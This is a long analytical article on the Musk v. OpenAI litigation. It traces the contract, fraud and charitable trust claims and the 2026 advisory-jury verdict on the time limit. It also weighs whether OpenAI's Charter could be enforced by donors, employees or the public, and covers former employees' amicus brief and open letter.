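The judge first considered the emails when Musk asked her to halt OpenAI's conversion. In her March 2025 order, she found that apart from the emails "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists". She rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence of any commitment made when seeking Musk's donations. But she thought it debatable whether the emails amounted to a contract or a trust, and called Musk's chances "a toss-up".

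Musk's best evidence was an exchange from September 2017. He told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment" to stay a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This comes closer to a bargain than anything from 2015, because Musk named a condition for his money and got an answer. But Altman expressed enthusiasm without making a commitment, and he did not say how long OpenAI would remain a nonprofit or whether it could own a for-profit company. Musk also stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million around then, although he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

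On 1 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on whether the contract and fraud claims could proceed. Both sides accepted that no single document was the contract. Musk argued that his emails with the defendants between 2015 and 2019 together formed a contract. The judge wrote only "The Court disagrees" and did not give him permission to try again.

The judge allowed the implied contract claim to proceed because Musk had adequately alleged conduct that could show an agreement, along with his own performance, a breach and harm. She did not find that an implied contract existed, since a judge at that stage assumes the factual allegations are true. To prove one, Musk would have had to show that his payments and OpenAI's early conduct were each side's part of a bargain. That would have been difficult, because donors give money and charities carry on their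 work in much the same way without any contract.

The judge required Musk to choose between overlapping claims, and on 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment over implied contract, according to the summary judgment order that FindLaw reproduces. Unjust enrichment is a claim to recover a benefit that the other side cannot fairly keep. It does not require an enforceable contract, so Musk did not have to prove one, though his claim still relied on an alleged "implied agreement". OpenAI objected that he had never expected to be paid for his contributions. In January 2026 the judge replied that this expectation is required of people who provide services, whereas Musk was trying to recover money.

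#### Fraud

Under California law, making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud. This theory, called promissory fraud, concerns the speaker's state of mind, so Musk could pursue it without proving a contract. He alleged that in late 2017 and early 2018, Altman and Brockman assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit even though they planned otherwise.

OpenAI asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), arguing that there had been no actionable false statement, that Musk had not justifiably relied on one, and that he had sued too late. The judge refused on 15 January 2026, partly because of Brockman's private notes from November 2017. Brockman had written that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if the founders adopted a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". The judge thought these notes could be read as showing an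 intention to deceive.

Musk had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", which made it harder for him to argue that he had believed the assurances. The judge left open whether he had believed them and when he should have discovered the alleged fraud. The case was decided on timing in May 2026.

The judge also refused summary judgment on Musk's claim of constructive fraud, which means breaching a duty of trust to someone by misleading them. The claim depended on Musk's separate argument that his donations had created a charitable trust.

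#### What became of each claim

| Federal claim | What happened before trial |
|---|---|
| Express contract | Dismissed on 1 May 2025, without permission to amend |
| Implied-in-fact contract | Allowed on 1 May 2025; dropped by Musk on 9 October 2025 |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith | Dismissed on 1 May 2025 as a duplicate of the implied contract claim, with permission to amend; no longer live by January 2026 |
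| Unjust enrichment | Survived against OpenAI on 15 January 2026; ended against Microsoft the same day |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Survived on 15 January 2026 |
| Aiding and abetting fraud | Dismissed on 1 May 2025 |
| Interference with contract | Dismissed against OpenAI's for-profit companies on 1 May 2025; ended against Microsoft on 15 January 2026, because Musk had dropped the contract claim it depended on |
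| False advertising under California law | Dismissed on 1 May 2025 |
| Racketeering | Dismissed on 1 May 2025, partly with permission to amend; no longer live by January 2026 |
| Most antitrust claims, unfair competition and federal false advertising | Put aside for a second phase after the judge divided the case on 4 April 2025; Musk's own part of the federal advertising claim was dismissed that May |

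None of these rulings addresses promissory estoppel. Musk pleaded it in the state case, but that case ended before the court ruled on it, so no judge has decided whether OpenAI's assurances were clear enough to support the claim.

At the trial, on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned Musk about the terms of his donation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged there was no contract. He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on a review of OpenAI's "corporate charter". If he was describing his first donations, he must have meant the certificate of incorporation, because OpenAI had not yet written the Charter.

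### Could the Charter itself be a contract?

Musk never argued that he had a contract based on the Charter, so his failure does not settle whether someone else could have one. Any such claim would face two difficulties in the Charter's text.

One requirement for a contract is agreement. A public statement can be an offer if it invites readers to close a deal by doing something specific. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), for example, the California Supreme Court treated a dealer's newspaper advertisement for a particular car at a stated price as an offer. In the Charter, OpenAI announced how it intended to behave but did not ask readers to do anything in return.

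A contract's terms must also be definite enough for a court to enforce. A judge would struggle to say when OpenAI had helped to "unduly concentrate power", or how far it must go to minimise conflicts of interest. The stop-and-assist clause is more concrete, but OpenAI left its specifics to later "case-by-case agreements". Courts do not usually enforce an agreement to agree on important terms later.

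#### A donor

Most of the money Musk gave OpenAI came from quarterly donations in 2016 and 2017, before the Charter, and something already given cannot be consideration for a later promise. After leaving the board, he paid just under $10 million more towards OpenAI's offices. He would have had trouble showing that he paid this in exchange for the Charter's promises, because according to the January 2026 order, he agreed to keep donating when he resigned in February 2018, before Altman sent him the draft Charter.

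A promissory estoppel claim would also have required Musk to show that the Charter influenced him. His false advertising claim failed on a similar point. In its May 2025 ruling, the court noted that he had agreed to fund OpenAI months before its first public announcement, which he helped write. A donor who first read the Charter in 2019 and then gave money because of it would have a stronger case on reliance, but would still need to show a clear promise.

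A new donor could avoid most of these problems with a signed gift agreement in which OpenAI promised to spend the money only on work that followed specified parts of the Charter. The parties would then have agreed on terms, and the donor would have given money in return for a promise. But the agreement would not let the donor control everything else OpenAI does. A California court might also treat the gift as a trust. The judge noted in March 2025 that the state's courts prefer that reading to a conditional gift unless the donor clearly stated that OpenAI would forfeit the money if it broke the condition.

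#### An employee

An employee can show consideration most easily, by pointing to their work. California courts also accept that an employer's policies can become part of an implied contract with its staff. But those cases usually concern pay, benefits or job security, whereas the Charter is about how OpenAI should treat the rest of the world. An employee would need evidence that OpenAI had offered compliance with the Charter as a term of the job, such as a sentence in an offer letter. Some former employees have described the Charter's role in recruitment, but being attracted by its principles would not show that they had bargained for OpenAI's compliance.

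The agreements that OpenAI says its employees have signed since 2019 are more promising, because they mention the Charter by name. Like the notice to investors, they seem mainly to protect OpenAI against complaints about lost profits. Whether they also give employees a right to hold OpenAI to the Charter would depend on their other terms, including any clause saying that the signed document is the whole agreement.

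Even an employee who persuaded a court that the Charter was binding might not be able to hold OpenAI to it for long. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court considered a telephone company's open-ended policy of protecting managers' jobs. It held that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. OpenAI could argue that it may withdraw the Charter on the same terms. The employee would also have to prove a personal loss, such as having turned down a better-paid job. A court would be more likely to award money for that loss than to take charge of OpenAI's research.

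A fraud claim may help a recruit more than a contract claim. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the leading California case on promissory fraud, a man sued his new employer for making false promises about pay and job security before he left a job in New York for one in Los Angeles. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the case against OpenAI. An OpenAI recruit would have to prove that the company did not intend to follow the Charter when it used the document to hire them. Evidence that OpenAI changed its mind later would not be enough.

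#### The public

A member of the public who has only read the Charter has no contract with OpenAI, because they gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for it. Paying for ChatGPT does not obviously change this, because a subscriber pays for a service under OpenAI's terms of use and would have to show that the Charter was part of that purchase.

The remaining possibility is to sue under someone else's contract, which an outsider can do if the parties made the contract for the outsider's benefit and intended to allow such a claim. Musk described the public as "express intended third-party beneficiaries" of the Founding Agreement, but that argument depended on there being a Founding Agreement. The investor agreements that named the Charter are real contracts, but a court would still have to find that OpenAI and its investors meant to let anyone sue them. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the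 California Supreme Court rejected such a claim from a far smaller group, unemployed residents of East Los Angeles who sued companies that had promised the federal government to create jobs there.

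## Did Musk's donations create a charitable trust, and what did the trial decide?

Musk's main claim at trial was that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken its terms by using a charity to build a business. This claim did not depend on a contract. No court has decided whether the trust existed. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding without ruling on the rest of his case.

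### How a gift becomes a trust

Someone who creates a trust hands property to a trustee, who must use it as the trust's terms require. In a charitable trust, those terms name a purpose instead of a person. The judge wrote in her January 2026 order, which FindLaw reproduces, that a charitable trust requires a donor who shows an intention to create one, property for the trustee to hold, and a charitable purpose.

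Intention is usually the hardest element to prove. A donor doesn't have to use the word "trust", but must intend to put the recipient under a duty. If a donor writes "I hope you will spend this on malaria", a charity that spends the money on tuberculosis has not breached a trust. The property requirement is simpler because money qualifies, although money is hard to trace years after a charity has mixed it with other funds and spent it. Scientific research counts as a charitable purpose.

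The judge took her test from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve* (1999). In that case, a donor had given the city land for a wildlife preserve, on terms that another organisation would get it if the city used it for anything else. The city later wanted to build a golf course there. The court held that this was a conditional gift and not a trust, because the deed had an explicit forfeiture clause. A recipient who breaks such a condition can lose the property, while a trustee who breaks a trust has to make good the loss and carry out the purpose. Musk had no forfeiture clause, so it was more natural for him to allege a trust.

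Many gifts to charities do not create a charitable trust. Under the Third Restatement of Trusts, a gift to a charitable institution for its "general purposes" becomes the institution's property, but a gift to the same institution "to support medical research" creates a trust.

A charity still can't spend unrestricted money however it likes. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity had leased out its hospital and planned to spend much of the rent on clinics. A California appeals court held that the charity's articles of incorporation committed it to running a hospital. The attorney general was enforcing a duty that came from the charity's own founding document. Musk needed more than that kind of duty, because his claim required terms that he had attached to his own money.

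OpenAI wrote the Charter about itself, so the Charter does not ordinarily set the terms of a charitable trust. It could do so only if a donor gave money specifically for what the Charter describes and OpenAI accepted the money on that basis.

### What Musk and OpenAI said about the $38 million

Musk gave about $25 million in quarterly payments during 2016 and 2017. The other $12.7 million covered the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020, and he paid most of it after leaving the board in February 2018.

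Musk testified before trial that he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. His written evidence from the early years consists of emails about shared aims. In March 2016, for instance, Musk answered "Sounds good" when Brockman described the organisation's altruistic goals to him. The next month Musk wrote that the power of AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

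These emails show why Musk gave, but they don't specify what OpenAI must do with the money. Nearly every large donor has similar reasons for giving. Musk could point out that the certificate of incorporation contained both of his themes, since it ruled out private gain and included the aim of open-sourcing technology "when applicable". OpenAI could reply that if Musk wanted only what the certificate already provided, he had made an ordinary gift to support the organisation.

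Musk's evidence from late 2017 onwards is more specific. Altman wrote in an email that he was "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman told Shivon Zilis that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to stay a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are more damaging. He wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

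The order of events is a problem for Musk. A donor sets the terms of a trust when making the gift, and OpenAI had received most of his money by the autumn of 2017. Assurances made then could have governed little more than the later rent payments. OpenAI raised this point against his fraud claim, and the judge replied that it concerned the amount of damages or the time limit. The point seems a more serious objection to the trust claim, since a broken assurance can't attach terms to money that OpenAI had accepted a year earlier.

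Other documents supported OpenAI. The paperwork for the intermediaries through which Musk gave described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". That wording governed his payments to the intermediaries, so it does not settle the terms on which OpenAI received the money, but it gives some reason to doubt that he was insisting on conditions. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed no agreement with Musk. There was also evidence that Musk had himself considered making the organisation a for-profit.

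The Charter was of little use to either side. OpenAI published it after Musk had given roughly three-quarters of the money, and it contains neither of his two terms. In the January 2026 order, the judge used the word "charter" only when describing OpenAI's argument that Musk gave for general purposes "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission", and she did not say which document she meant.

### The injunction and the motions to dismiss

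Musk first tested the trust claim by asking for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case was pending. To get one, a claimant normally has to show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, that the balance of hardship is in their favour, and that the injunction is in the public interest.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025 because he had not met the first requirement. The judge wrote that the emails were "highly suggestive", but that whether they had created a trust was a toss-up. The other three requirements depended on the answer, and she largely sided with Musk on each. If there was a trust, she found, preventing its breach would serve the public. She saw nothing unfair in briefly keeping OpenAI in its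 existing form, since Altman and Brockman had said they did not intend to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money, by which she meant tax-deductible donations, to fund a charity's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm".

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, read the order as good news for Musk. Stanford Law School's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quotes him as saying that the judge thought "there might well be a charitable trust" but needed more evidence. That fairly describes what she wrote about the emails. But she also said that Musk's $97 billion bid the previous month undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

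In the same order, the judge offered Musk an early trial on the conversion, in the autumn of 2025, because of the public interest at stake. She did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. The early trial opened in April 2026.

The March order also dealt with OpenAI's motion to dismiss the trust claim. In a footnote, the judge rejected OpenAI's challenge to Musk's standing. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the defendants also asked her to dismiss the case because it was filed too late. She declined because the two sides disagreed about when the breach happened, which a jury would have to decide. Musk lost much of the rest of his lawsuit in 2025. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a timeline of the case, records that she threw out his amended racketeering claims, and that in July she struck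 some of OpenAI's defences in a suit she considered "over-litigated".

### Why the judge sent the trust claim to trial

OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment that October. It argued that Musk lacked standing and that there was "otherwise no charitable trust" for him to enforce, because he had given the money for OpenAI's general purposes.

The judge rejected this on 15 January 2026 for two reasons. First, Musk had testified that he attached his two terms and OpenAI denied it, and a judge cannot resolve such a factual dispute without a trial. Second, she disagreed that a donor who already supports a charity's mission must add a further condition to create a trust. She observed that under the Restatement, a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though medical research is a large part of what a research hospital does. She thought the same was true of a condition that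 OpenAI, "a nonprofit and open-source organization, remain that way".

The comparison is open to question. A donor who gives a hospital money for research has restricted it to one use, but a donor who asks OpenAI to remain what it is has not chosen any particular use. OpenAI could reasonably call that a gift for general purposes. But Musk's terms were definite enough that OpenAI could break them, and a donor can care as much about who controls the work as about what the work is. An appeals court might have to settle the point if another donor brought a similar case. The judge did not accept Musk's broader argument that the rule about general gifts applies only to donors from the public and not to a charity's founders. She called it "novel, and unsupported" and left it aside.

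The judge also kept Microsoft in the case. Microsoft could be liable for aiding and abetting a breach of duty only if it actually knew of the breach; a vague suspicion was not enough. She cited a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". She also cited notes of a 2020 meeting in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of needing to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". She held that a jury could infer knowledge from this evidence, though no witness had said that anyone told Microsoft of a duty to Musk.

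### The trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 on three claims: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and aiding and abetting the breach against Microsoft. The fraud claims that had survived in January did not go to trial.

The nine jurors were an advisory jury, which federal judges can use when the parties have no right to a jury, as is usual with requests to enforce a trust. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* explains that the jury's findings would not bind the judge, who would decide whether the evidence supported Musk's claims and what remedy to order. She split the trial into a liability phase with the jury and a remedies phase without it.

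Musk demanded up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the higher figure in its title and adds that he wanted the money to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. The $134 billion figure came from his damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed that much of OpenAI's value to $38 million in donations. According to devtake, the judge told one of Musk's experts that the analysis seemed "devoid of connection to the underlying facts".

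The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. He spent hours on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 to cast doubt on Altman's honesty and commitment to the mission. He also questioned Brockman about the "morally bankrupt" note.

Altman and Brockman repeated OpenAI's account of Musk's failed bid for control, and said he had sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions. The Daily Journal reports that they also argued his claims were too late, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit had existed since 2019.

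Musk's own testimony helped the defence somewhat. According to the Daily Journal's summary, he told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of the equity. A donor who gave on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit would be unlikely to ask for equity in it. By the same account, Musk knew of a for-profit plan in 2018, which mattered for the time limit.

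In the trial's third week, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no decisive text message, document or contract had emerged, and quoted the judge as saying that the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The fullest news accounts of the trial don't mention the Charter. None of the three claims alleged a breach of it, so the jury had no reason to consider whether OpenAI had followed the Charter's four principles.

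### Why the jury stopped at the time limit

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, because memories fade, documents disappear, and people need to know at some point that nobody can reopen an old decision. Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft to it on 14 November 2024, so the time limits are counted back from those dates.

| Claim | Time allowed | The claim is too late if the clock started before |
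|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The limitations period normally starts when the harm occurs. Under California's discovery rule, it starts later if the claimant did not know of the harm, had no facts that would make a reasonable person suspect it, and could not have found out with reasonable effort. According to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), OpenAI had to show at trial that the alleged harm came before the cut-off, and Musk could then try to show that he had discovered it later. Suspicion is enough to start the period, so a claimant who has grounds for suspicion must investigate and can't wait for proof.

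OpenAI had a long list of warnings that Musk had received before August 2021:

- In 2017 he began to suspect that he was being "swindled", by his own testimony, and stopped his quarterly donations.
- In August 2018 Altman sent him a draft of the terms for the for-profit subsidiary.
- In March 2019 Altman sent him the draft announcement of it, and Musk asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.
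- In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion.
- In September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how much it had changed. He testified that a company with capped profits did not violate the nonprofit's goal, so the 2018 terms gave him no reason to sue. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told him the nonprofit would receive residual returns only after investors had made more than $250 billion, or that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the new company. Musk said that after his 2020 tweet, Altman reassured him by text that OpenAI was keeping to its mission as a nonprofit. He said he understood what had happened only when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion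 in January 2023.

This defence made Musk's strongest evidence a problem for him. That evidence, including Brockman's notes, came from 2017, and the nonprofit gave up its staff and technology after OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. The more convincingly he showed that the founders had betrayed him then, the harder it became to explain why he waited until 2024 to sue. To sue in time, he had to treat the 2019 company as acceptable and argue that the wrong lay in the later deals with Microsoft, when he was no longer a donor. His earlier state court case, filed in February 2024, would not have helped, because three years before that filing is February 2021, which is still after his tweet.

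The jury deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) describes a verdict form with eight questions, beginning with the time limit. The jurors unanimously found that the trust and unjust enrichment claims were both too late, and did not answer the questions about the alleged wrongdoing. The judge had already begun the remedies phase, and Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict.

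The judge accepted the jury's finding at once, saying she thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support" it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Michigan Public, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The Daily Journal attributes this to the time limit, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never reached the question about Microsoft. The likelier explanation, given in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, is that Microsoft could not be liable for aiding a breach once the breach claim itself had failed.

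### "Calendar technicality"

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He claimed that nobody following the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his warning that the result would create "a precedent to loot charities". Molo likewise told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

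OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive rather than technical, saying the jury had found that Musk held back his claims in order to use them against a competitor. He also said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts".

Molo's description is the accurate one. The jurors must have concluded that Musk knew or should have known enough to sue years earlier, which is a finding of substance about him. But they did not say why he waited, and they did not decide whether his account of OpenAI's promises was true. Musk overstated his side as well. A jury can find a claim too late without accepting that the wrong took place, so the verdict leaves open whether anyone stole anything. A trial verdict also does not set a precedent that other courts must follow, and California's attorney general has ten years to sue, not three.

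### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A losing party in federal court can usually appeal only after the judge has resolved the whole case. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal the trust ruling before those claims were resolved.

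Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported on 10 July that Musk had won an order that could lead to the court considering his antitrust claims, which have nothing to do with the Charter. His prospects look poor, since the judge said after the trial that there was "a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

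No appellate ruling had been reported by late November 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news article from 26 November that draws on Reuters, mentions the May defeat but no appellate ruling. The article previews another dispute, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. A Texas jury is due to hear that case in March 2027.

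Musk would have a hard time on appeal, because when someone should have become suspicious is a question of fact, and appeals courts overturn a trial court's factual findings only for clear error. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's decision, and Musk could challenge her findings without overcoming the deference that courts give to ordinary juries. But the judge heard the same witnesses as the jurors and agreed with them.

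Musk would do better to appeal on a question of law. California courts expect less vigilance from people who were entitled to trust the defendant. Musk could argue that Altman's reassurances excused him from investigating, and Subburam expects him to rely on those reassurances. Even a successful appeal would probably lead only to another trial, where a new jury might again find that he sued too late and not reach the other issues. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, said it was "not quite clear whether we ever will get to see" the substantive issues.

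### What the result means for the Charter and for later lawsuits

The judge and jury did not decide whether the Charter binds OpenAI, whether OpenAI has broken it, or whether it could supply the terms of a charitable trust. They also did not rule that OpenAI's conduct was lawful. In the January 2026 order, the judge held only that Musk had enough evidence for a trial, not that a trust existed.

That order is still the most useful part of the case for another donor. In it, a federal judge accepted that a donor may sue OpenAI over the terms of a gift, even one made through an intermediary, and that emails and testimony can be enough to get to trial without a signed document. The jury's finding about what Musk knew applies only to him. A donor who gave money after April 2018 and told OpenAI at the time that it was for work under the Charter's principles would have a closer connection to the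 Charter than Musk had.

Such a donor would need to act quickly. The restructuring of 28 October 2025 was public from the start, so under the same time limits a claim for unjust enrichment would expire in October 2027 and a claim for breach of trust in October 2028. OpenAI would probably argue that the deadlines fall even earlier, because the restructuring only completed a change it had announced in 2019. The donor could cite *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court held that each new breach of a recurring duty can start its own limitations period.

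The evidence from Musk's case both helps and hurts later claimants. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Piedmont Exedra that the worst documents about OpenAI's governance are now "permanently in the public record". Other donors can use Brockman's notes without going to court to obtain them. But donors who sue years from now will find it difficult to claim that they had no reason to be suspicious in 2026.

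These rules make gradual change especially hard to challenge. A donor who sued over the capped-profit company in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in control and that nothing had gone wrong yet. Musk waited until the change was unmistakable, and lost because the earlier steps had given him enough warning to sue sooner. OpenAI could also depart from the Charter gradually, and a private claimant would then have to find a step both serious enough to win on and recent enough to sue over.

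## What did former employees say the Charter meant?

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a brief for Musk's case that the Charter was a serious commitment, that it had helped persuade them to join, and that OpenAI could keep it only while the nonprofit controlled the business. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. Five of the twelve also signed an open letter to the California and Delaware attorneys general. Its more careful legal argument was that the certificate of incorporation creates the binding duty and the Charter helps show what that duty means.

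### The brief in Musk's case

An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case. A trial judge has "broad" discretion over whether to accept one, according to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024). If the judge accepts the brief, it joins the court record and she can consider its arguments when she rules.

The twelve had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. Goldman (2025) names all of them in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler, Gretchen Krueger, Jacob Hilton and Girish Sastry later also signed the open letter. The other seven were Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, William Saunders, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jeffrey Wu and Carroll Wainwright. Most of the twelve had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law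 professor, represented them and filed their request on 11 April 2025. They wanted the judge to reject the defendants' motions to dismiss Musk's lawsuit, though Markov wrote on X that their concern was the public interest and had "nothing to do with Elon Musk".

Much of the brief was about recruitment. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the group wrote that the Charter's commitment to benefit all of humanity had been central to their decision to join. They said OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to recruit people worried about AI safety, and that some had turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. They also said executives repeatedly told staff how important the structure was to the mission, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025).

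The brief also covered how OpenAI would make decisions under the Charter, with the stop-and-assist clause as an example. Under the plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024, the nonprofit would have kept shares in the business but given up control. The former employees argued that OpenAI could then "no longer credibly commit" to the clause, because shareholders would want it to "race ahead to catch up" with a leading rival. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what executives said, and it is persuasive about incentives, because investors would have the most reason to oppose the clause just when it applied. But it concerns whether OpenAI would keep its promise, and a court would also need a legal ground to enforce that promise.

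The group concluded that, legally, a nonprofit that agreed to give up its controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission". MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025) reports that they thought such a change would also contradict the Charter's commitments and "breach the trust" of employees, donors and others who had relied on those commitments. Despite the similar wording, this is different from Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust. Feeling betrayed does not make employees beneficiaries of a trust, and the group mostly described their own reliance on OpenAI's promises, not Musk's.

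#### Markov's declaration

Markov attached a three-page declaration that was harsher than the brief. He wrote that Altman had lied to employees about his role in making departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise OpenAI, and inferred from this that Altman was probably also lying about OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. He had come to see the Charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while providing "no real check on OpenAI's growth".

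Because Markov worked for Anthropic by then, OpenAI could easily argue that he was biased. But he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

Markov's declaration conflicts with the rest of the brief, because if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, it is harder to argue that the restructuring would remove a working safeguard. His account would be more useful in a fraud case, where the question is whether the speaker intended to keep the promise. Even there it would be weak evidence, because he based his conclusion on Altman's conduct on another subject. It does not show what OpenAI intended when it published the Charter in 2018.

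Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff drew on both versions, saying that Altman had presented the charitable mission "as binding" and used it as a "prop" to exploit Musk and top AI researchers (Ghaffary and Nayak, *Ex-OpenAI staff oppose startup overhaul in Musk legal fight*).

#### Why the judge refused it

The judge refused the brief on 1 May 2025, in a footnote to her ruling on the motions to dismiss, mainly because it made factual assertions. A judge at that stage takes the complaint's facts as true, so further testimony about what OpenAI had told its staff could not affect the ruling.

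She had accepted Encode's brief a few months earlier. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as puzzling and raises the possibility that all the parties had consented to that brief. But Encode told the court that OpenAI and Microsoft did not consent. A commenter gave a better explanation. Encode was addressing Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, and a judge deciding such a request looks at evidence and considers the public interest. Another commenter pointed out that Musk could have asked the former employees to give evidence directly, which would have allowed OpenAI's lawyers to cross-examine them.

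The judge did not rely on the brief in the ruling that refused it, and it never joined the record for her later ones.

### The April letter to the attorneys general

The open letter from Not For Private Gain is dated 17 April 2025, six days after the brief and two weeks before the judge refused it. Ten of its signers had worked at OpenAI. The rest included Lessig and several other law professors, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, and representatives of advocacy groups. According to Fortune, the group also sent the letter to the nonprofit's board.

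Writing to the attorneys general avoided two of the brief's problems, because attorneys general can sue over a charity's purpose without having relied on a promise and can gather facts from anyone.

The letter's main argument starts from the purpose clause in the certificate, as amended in 2020. Building AGI is one way to pursue the mission stated there, so the mission must take priority over any wish to build AGI first or to profit from it. The letter quotes Greg Brockman's 2019 statement that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

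The coalition next relied on the rule from *Oberly v. Kirby* that a charity's directors have no power to approve a transaction that clearly threatens its purpose. It argued that giving up control of a leading AI company would do so at any price, because money could no longer buy the nonprofit the same influence over how AGI develops. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. It also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate.

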